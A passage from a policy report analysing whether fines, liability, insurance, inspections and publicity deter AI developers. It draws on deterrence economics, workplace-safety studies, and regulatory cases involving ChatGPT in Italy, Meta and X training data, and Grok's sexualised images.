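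Share ownership reduces this problem. If investors expect a fine, the share price falls when the investigation becomes public, which may be years before the company pays, and managers who own shares lose money then. But investors cannot allow for a breach they do not know about, so managers who sell their shares before anyone discovers it keep their gains.

Even a company that wants to comply may fail to control its staff. Shavell mentions this as one reason courts still find companies negligent when taking care would have been cheaper. A larger fine on the company gives it more reason to supervise its managers, but penalties on the managers, or contracts that let the company reclaim their bonuses, would still apply after they left.

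### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot pay more in fines or damages than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) shows that a company takes only as much care as if the harm were the smaller of the actual harm and its assets, multiplied by the chance that victims sue. A developer with assets of $10 billion and a 50% chance of being sued would treat a $50 billion disaster as though it cost $5 billion.

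Developers take gradually less care as these incentives weaken. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and spending $x million on precautions reduces the probability of an accident to 1 / (1 + x). A developer certain to pay for the harm at once would spend $9 million, leaving a 10% chance of an accident. If victims would sue only one time in four, it would spend $4 million and the chance would rise to 20%. If payment were certain but three years late, at a discount rate of 10%, it would spend $7.7 million and the chance would be 11.5%. An ordinary delay therefore reduces precautions, but much less than a low chance of being sued does.

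Inability to pay matters most for the worst harms. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers a system that kills one million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even greater.

A similar problem arises in ordinary cases when a developer is close to failure. If its early release succeeds, it can afford a fine later, but if the release fails, it goes bankrupt and pays little or nothing. It may therefore take a risk that a financially secure competitor would avoid. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists financial distress among the conditions that distort a company's precautions, along with the hope of a government rescue.

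One way around the problem is to charge developers for near misses. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been catastrophic. If there were about 100 such incidents for every $500 billion catastrophe, the developer would owe an extra $5 billion for each incident. It would have to pay while it was still solvent and the courts were still working. But another LawAI post acknowledges that this fails if a catastrophe comes without smaller incidents first. Courts would also find it hard to decide how close an incident came to catastrophe, and developers would have strong reasons to contest their decisions.

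### Many releases before the first fine

At the pace of Anthropic's Opus line, a developer would release about 19 models in three years. If it gains $100 million each time by skipping the same test, and pays its first fine after three years, it will have gained $1.9 billion by then.

Repetition also makes discovery more likely. If each breach has an independent 20% chance of leading to a fine, the chance that at least one of the 19 does is over 98%. This changes little if the regulator punishes only that breach. But if the first discovery leads the regulator to check all the other releases, the developer will almost certainly be fined for every one, and the fine needed per release, before any allowance for delay, falls from $500 million to just over $100 million. A regulator that investigates a developer's general practice can therefore deter a repeat offender with much smaller fines, provided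 it can still prove what happened with the earlier models.

Repeat offenders may also face consequences before they are fined. A developer under investigation can expect closer scrutiny of its next release, which may be only two months away.

Other developers also learn more about p from the first fines. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that well-publicised enforcement may do more by making penalties seem certain than through its direct effect on the offender. If the first case takes three years, developers must plan all 19 releases without that information.

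### Liability or safety regulation

A government can make developers pay for harm after it happens, which economists call liability, or require precautions whether or not harm follows, which they call safety regulation. The EU AI Act is safety regulation because a developer can breach it without harming anyone, although the penalty still comes after the breach. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases the choice between the two on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

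Developers usually know more about their own models than officials do, which favours liability. In Shavell's model of liability and regulation, the regulator knows only the average danger and has to set one standard for everyone. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. Replacing models quickly makes this worse, because a standard written for one model may not suit its successor. But governments may have intelligence that developers lack about how foreign states misuse models, and they can compare incident reports from several companies. Developers may also misjudge what they do know. Trout finds overconfidence common in this young industry, with its many venture-backed companies.

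A large developer can probably pay for most privacy breaches or copyright infringements, but not for a catastrophe, so whether penalties can deter it depends partly on the type of harm.

The chance of a lawsuit also varies. A publisher that finds its articles in a model's answers knows whom to sue, but someone who loses money to a fraudulent message may never learn which model wrote it. Curl and Rozenshtein add that many victims cannot afford a lawyer, or have each lost too little to justify a case even when the total harm is large. Regulation works better for these scattered harms because it does not rely on the victims to act.

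Liability saves money in one respect, because courts and lawyers have work only when harm occurs. If officials examined every flagship model before release, they would have about 46 a year to review at the 2026 pace, and most of these might never cause serious harm. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive.

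In Shavell's model, using both regulation and liability is usually best. Regulation sets a minimum standard, and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. The minimum can then be lower than under regulation alone, which saves the safer companies money. But if companies are very unlikely to be sued, or have far too few assets to pay for the harm, liability adds nothing and only the standard reduces the risk. For frontier models, this suggests using both for ordinary harms and relying mainly on regulation for catastrophes.

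Deterrence also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can lead companies to take proper care each time but do a risky activity too often. A developer that tested every model properly would not be liable under a negligence rule, however many models it released. Strict liability would make it take into account the expected harm from each additional release.

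### The case for waiting until harm occurs

After-the-fact rules have advantages besides cost. Before a release, officials have to predict what millions of people will do with a general-purpose model. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that preventive rules can therefore easily be too broad. After an incident, investigators know what went wrong, and they can examine the developer's conduct closely because they have only a few cases. Lawmakers can then aim new rules at dangers that have appeared.

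A system that acts only after harm also lets harmless models reach users without delay. If nine models in ten cause no serious harm, an approval system still delays all ten, and the public loses the benefits of the nine in the meantime.

After-the-fact rules also don't give officials the power to decide who may enter the market. A large company can afford a long approval process better than a new competitor can, and it has more opportunity to influence the officials who run it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that attempts to restrict dangerous capabilities often require centralised power, and they cite legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that companies in highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators.

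These arguments depend on courts deciding cases roughly correctly after the harm. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of an unpredictable lawsuit discourages companies from entering a market or innovating. Clear safety standards can encourage both, especially if a company that meets them owes reduced damages or none. Early AI cases seem likely to be unpredictable, so even a developer that dislikes regulation might prefer a standard it can meet in advance.

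The main objection to after-the-fact rules is that some harm cannot be reversed. Society can learn from a defective chatbot, but it cannot bring back the dead or, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, rerun an election that a fake video has swayed. They also point out that some harms, such as a cyberattack on essential services, happen too quickly for a later remedy to help. Victims bear the loss first and must seek compensation afterwards, whereas developers and their customers pay for precautions from the start.

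A penalty for irreversible harm is useful only as a deterrent, because compensation may be impossible and an order to stop comes too late. But a developer could not pay for the largest irreversible harms, so deterrence is weakest for the harms it most needs to prevent. This is a strong argument for some precautions before release, at least for models that could cause a catastrophe. The argument is much weaker for harms that a developer can correct and pay for.

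Rules that apply before release also need penalties behind them, but violators can be much more likely to face those penalties. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that it is easier to check whether a developer submitted a model for review than whether its internal safety practices match its public promises. If a developer had a 95% chance of paying a fine within a year for releasing a model without review, a fine of about $116 million would cancel a gain of $100 million at a discount rate of 10%. A simple duty that officials can easily check therefore needs a far smaller fine than a vague duty to be careful.

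### Compulsory insurance

Requiring developers to insure against the damage their models might do could bring the cost of a future lawsuit forward, because they would have to pay a premium before release. In Shavell's basic account, an insurer that can observe a company's precautions charges a premium equal to the expected harm, so the company saves money immediately by taking more care.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Ignoring its own costs, an insurer would charge a premium of $10 million a year to cover that risk. If leaving out a safety test raised the chance to 5 in 10,000, the premium would rise by $40 million, to $50 million. The developer would pay that increase years before a court could order it to pay anything. Victims could collect up to the policy's limit even if the developer had gone bankrupt.

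Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. It is worst when the insurer cannot see what precautions a company takes, and a model that changes every two months is hard to assess. Trout describes cases from other industries in which insurers set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to hide information. In other cases, insurers audited companies, spread good practice and paid for safety research.

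Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes a narrow requirement for developers to insure against catastrophes. A specialised insurer would cover a few major developers, ideally as a mutual owned by its policyholders. A developer could not legally meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned itself. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil discusses compulsory insurance for deploying advanced systems and also for training them, so that accidents before release would be covered.

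Many established insurers are moving away from AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Several start-ups now offer specialist cover, according to a LawAI post by an employee of one of them. Legally requiring developers to carry insurance might create enough demand for a proper market, but if insurers still refused to offer cover, the requirement would stop developers from releasing models.

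Insurance does not solve the problem of low odds that a company will be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that without liability behind it, insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of their risks. If only one victim in five would win a lawsuit, the insurer expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm and can set the premium accordingly. The law may also limit what a policy can cover. Shavell notes that US law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages. If lawmakers treated regulatory fines the same way, compulsory insurance would make companies pay earlier for compensating victims, through premiums, but fines would come as late as before.

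## What do other industries show about late, small or uncertain penalties?

If companies calculate as Becker assumed, a fine deters them moderately less when it comes a few years late, and much less when they are unlikely to have to pay it. Researchers have tested parts of this on students, drivers, factories and listed companies. Few studies could change one feature of a penalty while holding the others constant, and those that did deserve the most weight.

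### Delay

The evidence on delay comes mostly from studies of individuals. In *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats* ("celerity" means swiftness), Nagin and Pogarsky (2001) surveyed 252 University of Arizona students about drinking and driving. The certainty and severity of punishment predicted whether students said they would offend, certainty much more robustly, but the speed of punishment did not. The students' answers may differ from what they would actually do.

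Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, observed 296 people playing a card game for money in a Harvard laboratory. Players had four chances to cheat. Cheating raised a player's expected earnings for a round from about 42 to 65 cents, even allowing for a 25% chance of detection. Players who were caught paid a dollar and sat out a round. The researchers varied both when players learned the verdict and when the punishment followed.

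| Verdict | Punishment | Share of chances players used to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Immediate | 38.2% |
| Immediate | Two rounds after the verdict | 53.2% |
| Two rounds later | Right after the verdict | 50.4% |
| Two rounds later | Two rounds after the verdict | 37.5% |

Delaying only the punishment increased cheating, as expected if people discount future penalties. Delaying the verdict as well brought cheating back down, which the researchers attribute to the dread of not knowing. Each group had only 66 to 85 people, so these differences are uncertain.

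An AI developer would be in the position of the last row, because it waits years for a decision and then years more for the appeal. But the experiment isn't enough to conclude that slow cases deter a developer as well as fast ones, because its longest wait was a few rounds of a 45-minute session. Dread also probably affects a company with a finance department less than it affects a person, and the company probably gains more from paying late.

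The best field evidence comes from speeding tickets in Říčany, a town near Prague. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) studied 14,250 tickets from the first months of a new camera system, when missing approvals and a backlog delayed some by up to three months. They later had the town's software randomise the order in which staff processed another 11,250 tickets. Staff sent some of these within four days and the rest typically after two to four weeks.

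After receiving a ticket, drivers were 34% to 44% less likely to speed, and the improvement lasted. Late tickets worked about as well as prompt ones. An early paper from the same project, Dušek and Traxler (2015), reported an effect more than twice as large for tickets that arrived within a month, but the later analysis did not confirm this.

Delay did reduce the share of drivers who paid on time, by 7% to 9% when a ticket went out four or more weeks late. Dušek and Traxler think drivers took a slow ticket as a sign of weak enforcement and concluded they could safely ignore the deadline. Similarly, if a regulator takes a year to send its first request for information, AI developers may delay answering the second.

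Many experts expect swiftness to matter more than this. In Dušek and Traxler's survey of crime researchers, 48% thought that it plays a major role in deterrence, although 35% knew of no evidence about it. Tyler (2024) ranks swiftness second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin and Pogarsky, however, found an effect of severity but no effect of swiftness.

The disagreement arises partly because real programmes usually change several things at once. Hawaii's HOPE programme jailed probationers for a few days soon after each detected violation. Its first evaluation found less drug use and crime, and many people credited the speed of the punishment. But the programme also changed how certain and severe punishment was, and later trials of similar programmes failed to reproduce its results.

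The deterrent effect may also depend on the kind of offence. *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, by Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, compared 41 police areas in England and Wales from 1994 to 2008. Faster cases were associated with less theft, but not with significantly less burglary or violence. Better detection was associated with less theft and burglary. Theft cases took 104 days on average from offence to outcome, so even the slower areas handled them quickly compared with competition law cases.

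None of these studies covers a company that waits four years for a decision. The most applicable finding is from Říčany, where drivers slowed down only after the ticket arrived. A late fine might change a developer's conduct as much as an early one, but the developer could release many more faulty models before changing.

### Inspections and the odds of being caught

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, an economist at Berkeley, and two colleagues compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), testimony to a committee of the US Congress, reports that injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% after an inspection. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers detected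 no loss of jobs or sales.

The agency chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from and had to find matching firms for comparison themselves. Because the comparison was therefore not entirely random, the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as moderate.

The researchers took their injury figures from insurance claims because they did not trust the firms' own logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller records, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. Regulators that count AI incidents from developers' reports will face the same problem, because effective enforcement may at first increase the number of incidents reported.

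A federal programme allowed a stricter test because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, chose at random which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The sample covered 13,251 workplaces. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, serious injuries fell by an estimated 4% at inspected workplaces, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

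Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, reported a larger effect from the same programme, with 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per inspection. The difference is probably partly because the first estimate covered only four years and did not adjust for OSHA inspecting 24% of the control group within the next three years. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used a cutoff in OSHA's selection rule instead of the lottery. They estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 cases per 100 full-time workers, including milder injuries, and that most of the prevented cases were in manufacturing.

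Inspections therefore seem to have a modest effect on the workplaces inspected. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, found that one inspection also reduced the rate of serious injuries at the company's other sites by 2.2% over four years, and by 7.7% at its other sites in the same region. They detected no effect on other companies.

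OSHA can treat a breach of a safety standard as a repeat violation if another of the company's sites broke the same standard within the previous three years. An AI regulator could similarly count a fault in one model against the developer if its next model has the same fault.

A regulator could inspect frontier AI developers far more often than most workplaces are inspected, but its chance of detecting a breach could still be low. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) reports that OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million US workplaces in 2016. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could examine every one of them each year. But a dangerous fault in a model may appear only in response to unusual requests, which would make it harder to find than a missing guardrail on a staircase.

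The effect of penalties on the chance of an AI catastrophe would also be hard to measure. Researchers can detect a 9% fall in injuries across thousands of workplaces because injuries are common. Catastrophes are too rare, and seven developers too few, for anyone to detect a fall of that size, so a regulator would have to judge its success by safety practices or smaller incidents.

### Do fines add anything to inspections?

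An inspection might reduce injuries because the company fears a fine or because the inspector points out a danger that nobody had noticed. Reviews of the research disagree about which matters. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* drew on 43 studies. It found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and that neither advisory visits nor inspections without penalties do, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *A recent study finds inspections that result in penalties for regulatory non-compliance motivate employers to improve*.

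A Cochrane review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, was much more cautious. It concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and that the effect of fines is uncertain. It rated the evidence as low or very low quality.

The disagreement is probably mostly about how far to trust imperfect studies. Inspectors fine workplaces where they find violations, and those workplaces have more room to improve than ones without violations. Comparing the two groups can therefore make fines look more effective than they are. Imposing fines at random would avoid this bias, but few agencies would agree to do it.

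Research on corporate crime as a whole has reached a similar result. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies available up to summer 2012. A later meta-analysis by three of the same researchers, *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016), combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. It sorted measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of these. When governments used only one type of measure, only regulatory policy had a significant effect.

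These studies are a reason not to rely on fines alone, but they do not prove that large fines fail. On Becker's account, a fine smaller than the gain from the offence should not deter anyone, so the average effect of many small fines cannot show what a large one would do. OSHA considered penalties of $40,000 large enough to publicise. California's $1 million limit for AI developers is much higher in dollars but probably smaller relative to the company's size, so these studies are a better guide to the American state laws than to an EU fine of 3% of turnover.

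### Publicity and the effect on rivals

In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. It did not announce the cutoff, so workplaces just above it should have resembled those just below it except for the publicity. The published version of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this similarity to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others.

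In the 2017 draft, a press release reduced violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres by 73%, or 1.7 violations per workplace. Serious accidents also became less frequent. The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release, while the draft estimated 40 or more. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the method of calculation, but both versions imply that publicity is cost-effective for a regulator with a small budget.

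Johnson's explanation is that employers feared their workers' reaction. After a press release, nearby employers improved a great deal where unions were strong, including those without a union of their own, but not at all where unions were weak. An article from the American Economic Association notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect. In the same article, Johnson suggests that social media could partly replace them, and mentions workers at Google who already use it to publicise their employer's bad practices.

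A press release influenced rival companies when inspections alone did not, probably because rivals seldom hear about inspections, while OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers and the trade press. Fines also seem to influence other companies more than inspections alone do. Shimshack and Ward (2005), whose work Johnson summarises in the draft, found that US environmental inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while those without a fine had no detectable effect on them.

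Financial regulation provides less encouraging evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces US rules on company accounts and share trading. *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) summarises a study which found that isolated enforcement in an industry had no effect on other firms in that industry. Changing their behaviour probably takes sustained and repeated action. SEC cases had more effect on other firms in competitive industries.

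The two findings are compatible if a company's response depends on how much it learns about its own risk. OSHA's policy was new, and many managers had probably given little thought to inspections before they read about one nearby. Listed companies already know that the SEC exists, so they learn little from one more case.

Like the listed companies, AI developers know their regulators well, and they will all read the AI Office's first decision whether or not it issues a press release. They would still learn a great deal from it, because nobody yet knows how the Commission will use its powers. Later decisions would have to come regularly to sustain the effect.

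Pressure from staff is harder to predict. Skilled AI researchers can easily move to a competitor, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions gave the workers in Johnson's study. But those workers were protecting themselves from injury, whereas most of the harm from an AI model would fall on strangers. Employees who own shares would also lose money if the company slowed down.

### Losses on the stock market

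A fine may be the smaller part of what a company loses. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 firms that the SEC pursued from 1978 to 2002 for misrepresenting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The firms lost far more in market value, because investors expected them to sell less and to pay more for loans and contracts.

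*When the Watchdog Speaks* (Zhang, Smales and Chan, 2025), a more recent study still in progress, finds a smaller fall in share prices across a wider range of cases. It examines two decades of SEC press releases. Share prices fell by about 0.8% in the week after the SEC announced an enforcement action and did not quickly recover. The fall was larger for more speculative companies.

Even 0.8% is a lot of money for a large company. If a developer is worth $500 billion and has a turnover of $50 billion, a 0.8% fall in its value would cost its shareholders $4 billion within days of the news. The highest fine for breaking the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models would be $1.5 billion.

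The reaction may be smaller for AI developers. A company that falsifies its accounts has deceived the investors who set its share price. Investors and customers have less reason to leave a company whose model harms outsiders, especially if the model is cheap and works well for customers. Investors in a fast-growing company may even welcome evidence that it releases products sooner than its rivals. They may also learn little about future sales from news about a model that the developer has already replaced. The reaction would probably be strongest if the breach cast doubt on the company's honesty, for example because it had falsified a safety report that its business customers relied on.

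### Heavier penalties for repeat offenders

A regulator can also make small fines more effective by threatening repeat offenders with harsher treatment. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency imposes higher fines on repeat offenders and designates them "high priority violators". A plant that pollutes therefore risks a fine now and stricter treatment later, which it can avoid by investing in cleaner equipment.

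Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effect of this threat in *Escalation of Scrutiny*. Their data covered 107,705 plants, according to Figueiredo's *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?* In their model, each plant decides when to invest based on what it expects the regulator to do, and plants differ in how burdensome they find investment, fines and the designation. They calculated that if the agency treated every violation alike, pollution damage would be 164% higher with the same total fines. Fines would have to be about six times as large to keep damage at its present level.

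These figures come from a simulation, since the agency never stopped escalating, and they depend on plants looking ahead roughly as the model assumes. The direction of the result is still plausible, because most plants found the designation itself a burden, beyond any fine.

*Short memories?* found that SEC enforcement immediately reduced leaks of confidential information by company insiders, but the effect of tougher sanctions lasted only about 24 months. The inspections in California had an effect for at least five years. The difference may be that a factory which installs a guardrail keeps it, whereas an insider is tempted again by every piece of news. Skipping a safety test is more like leaking, because a developer faces the choice again with each model. At the pace of Anthropic's Opus line, a developer would release about 13 models in 24 months.

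Penalties that escalate with repeat violations should, in principle, suit AI developers. There are few developers, so a regulator can keep track of each one's record, and they release models often enough to care how the regulator will treat the next one. Closer scrutiny of every later release could cost a developer more than a fine if it delayed those releases by even a week or two. New York's law sets a higher maximum penalty for later violations, but even that is very little for the companies it covers.

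Regulators can't treat a company as a repeat offender until they have established a first offence, which can take years. OSHA usually issues penalties a few weeks after an inspection, so a company can soon have a record. If an AI case took four years, like the median EU antitrust case, a developer releasing models at the pace of Opus would release about 25 before it could be treated as a repeat offender. A quick decision with a small fine might therefore deter more than a slow one with a large fine, because stricter treatment could begin with the next model.

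## What have AI developers done when regulators or courts acted against them?

In the best-known AI cases, developers have changed their products within weeks of a regulator's first action or the first lawsuit, long before they could be made to pay fines or damages. Changes made that quickly can reach a model while people are still using it. But developers often had other reasons to make the same changes at the time, including press coverage, customer pressure and their own plans, and some of the changes did not last.

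### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using a model called GPT-3.5. The company had no office in the EU at the time. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before the order, but only paying subscribers could use it.

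On 11 April the Garante said it would suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. By then OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and added an age check. The Cross-Border Data Forum attributes these changes to the order, not the later fine.

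The order explains the timing of OpenAI's changes well, since OpenAI had lost its whole Italian market and could get it back only by meeting the conditions. It explains the content of the changes less completely. OpenAI let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training, and in the same announcement it promised a subscription for businesses, which have their own reasons to want privacy. It might well have built the opt-out at some point anyway. Several other European authorities were also opening investigations, so OpenAI could expect similar orders in larger markets.

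OpenAI seems to have been less thorough once the service was back. In April 2023 the Garante had also told it to run a public information campaign, but later found that OpenAI had not done so, according to PPC Land, a trade news site.

On 2 November 2024, 19 months after its emergency order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT without a valid legal basis, telling users too little, failing to report the March 2023 breach and launching without age checks. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. By then OpenAI had removed GPT-3.5 from ChatGPT, and the main model was GPT-4o. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, a month after OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

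The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land reports that OpenAI raised ten objections and the judge examined only one, about which country's authority had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a single establishment in the EU answers to that country's authority for its cross-border activities. OpenAI had registered an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and the Irish authority recognised it as the company's establishment on 15 February 2024. The judge held that jurisdiction can move at any time before a final decision, so the Garante should have sent its file to the Irish authority, as other authorities had done.

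Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, two specialists in data protection law, doubt that the Irish authority has power over what OpenAI did before it had an establishment in Ireland, according to PPC Land's summary of their critique of the ruling. If it doesn't, nobody can punish the launch. Another developer could then launch from outside the EU, put up with any emergency orders, and open a subsidiary in the country whose regulator it prefers. A single judge made the ruling at first instance, and a higher court may disagree. The AI Act does not have this weakness, because the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models wherever the developer is based.

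The annulment is part of a wider record of GDPR fines being overturned or left uncollected, which a developer would consider when estimating its chance of paying. Regulators have imposed €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, and companies have overturned or are still contesting about €2.8 billion of that, according to Alliance Risk figures cited by PPC Land. Some of the contested fines will be upheld. The campaign group noyb calculates that the Irish authority had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on major companies, and most of the rest were under appeal.

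The Italian case apparently had little effect on other developers. In January 2025, less than three months after the fine, the Garante banned the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had not addressed GDPR requirements. The ban was still in force in March 2026. DeepSeek had argued that EU law did not apply to it, so it may have ignored the precedent as irrelevant.

### Training on Europeans' posts

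Ireland's data protection authority has obtained changes without fining anyone. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on the public posts of adults in Europe. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on the models' output, the Cross-Border Data Forum reports. During the pause, Meta released several versions of its Llama model, presumably without training them on those posts. Because the agreement concerned the training data, it applied to each new version without further action by the regulator.

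X agreed to its regulator's demands faster. In August 2024, the month Grok-2 came out, the Irish authority asked the country's High Court for an urgent order to stop X using Europeans' posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In September, X agreed to permanently stop using European posts from May to August 2024 for this purpose, and the authority ended the case. The agreement did not settle whether X could train Grok on other European posts, and in April 2025 the authority opened a new inquiry into the use of such posts for training.

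### Grok's sexualised images

Around the end of 2025, X users found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. At least 23,000 of the resulting images showed the sexual abuse of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Grok 4.1 was the main chat model at the time, but a separate image generator made the images.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 9 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account on X to paying subscribers. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and by 15 January X had announced measures to stop the account from creating intimate images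 of people.

X acted within ten days of Ofcom's first contact. Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had yet ordered it to change the product, but India's IT ministry had done so on 2 January. The Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Britain's data protection authority followed on 3 February.

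Regulators were one of several pressures on X. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) notes that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, newspapers around the world covered the story, and X faced a possible ban in Britain. X stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing everywhere, but it blocked the generation of new images of that kind only in countries where they were illegal. The law probably explains the national blocks, since bad publicity alone would not have led X to vary its restrictions by country, but either the law or bad publicity could explain the worldwide restriction.

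The restrictions only partly worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and that guides to getting round the limits were circulating openly.

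It may matter that these deepfakes were on Grok.com and not on X. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the standalone chatbot for creating illegal images. British law covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography, and a private exchange with a chatbot can fall outside all three. X and xAI first restricted the Grok account on X, where Ofcom had power. However, Grok.com also had fewer public posts for journalists to find, so the companies may simply have dealt with the more visible problem.

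While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that some accounts without a verified age could still open pornography on X. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In October Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making any finding. Companies therefore have a good reason to cooperate, because correcting a fault early can reduce the number of faults they might be penalized for. But when Ofcom drops an issue without a finding, other platforms have no ruling to learn from.

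X made further promises in May, this time about hate speech and terrorist content. The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* reports that X promised to review suspect posts within 24 hours on average, to review at least 85% of them within 48 hours, and to send Ofcom figures every quarter. Its first report in October showed that it had met the speed targets, although Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed the material. Regular figures at least allow a regulator to notice when a company's performance worsens. X's announcement about Grok in January included nothing comparable, though Ofcom tested the chatbot itself in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert.

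By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor Ofcom had reached even preliminary findings about Grok's images. Ofcom had warned that such cases typically take months. It has moved faster against smaller companies, investigating more than 90 platforms and imposing six fines in less than a year, including one on an AI "nudification" site. EU lawmakers also acted faster than the Commission. Their ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, less than a year after the scandal. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much if the Commission does not enforce existing ones.

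Those older rules had failed to make X careful beforehand. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that X hadn't assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports, and that in one it had rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Weeks before the scandal, the European Commission had fined X €120 million under the same Act. That fine was for transparency breaches, and xAI had probably planned its image tools long before, so this isn't a fair test of whether fines deter. But there is no sign that X responded by looking for other breaches.

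When SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later prepared to sell shares to the public, it gave investors an estimate of the legal risks connected with Grok: more than €460 million, according to Clubic. The sum is small for a company of SpaceX's size, but managers had to estimate it before any regulator had reached a decision.

### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

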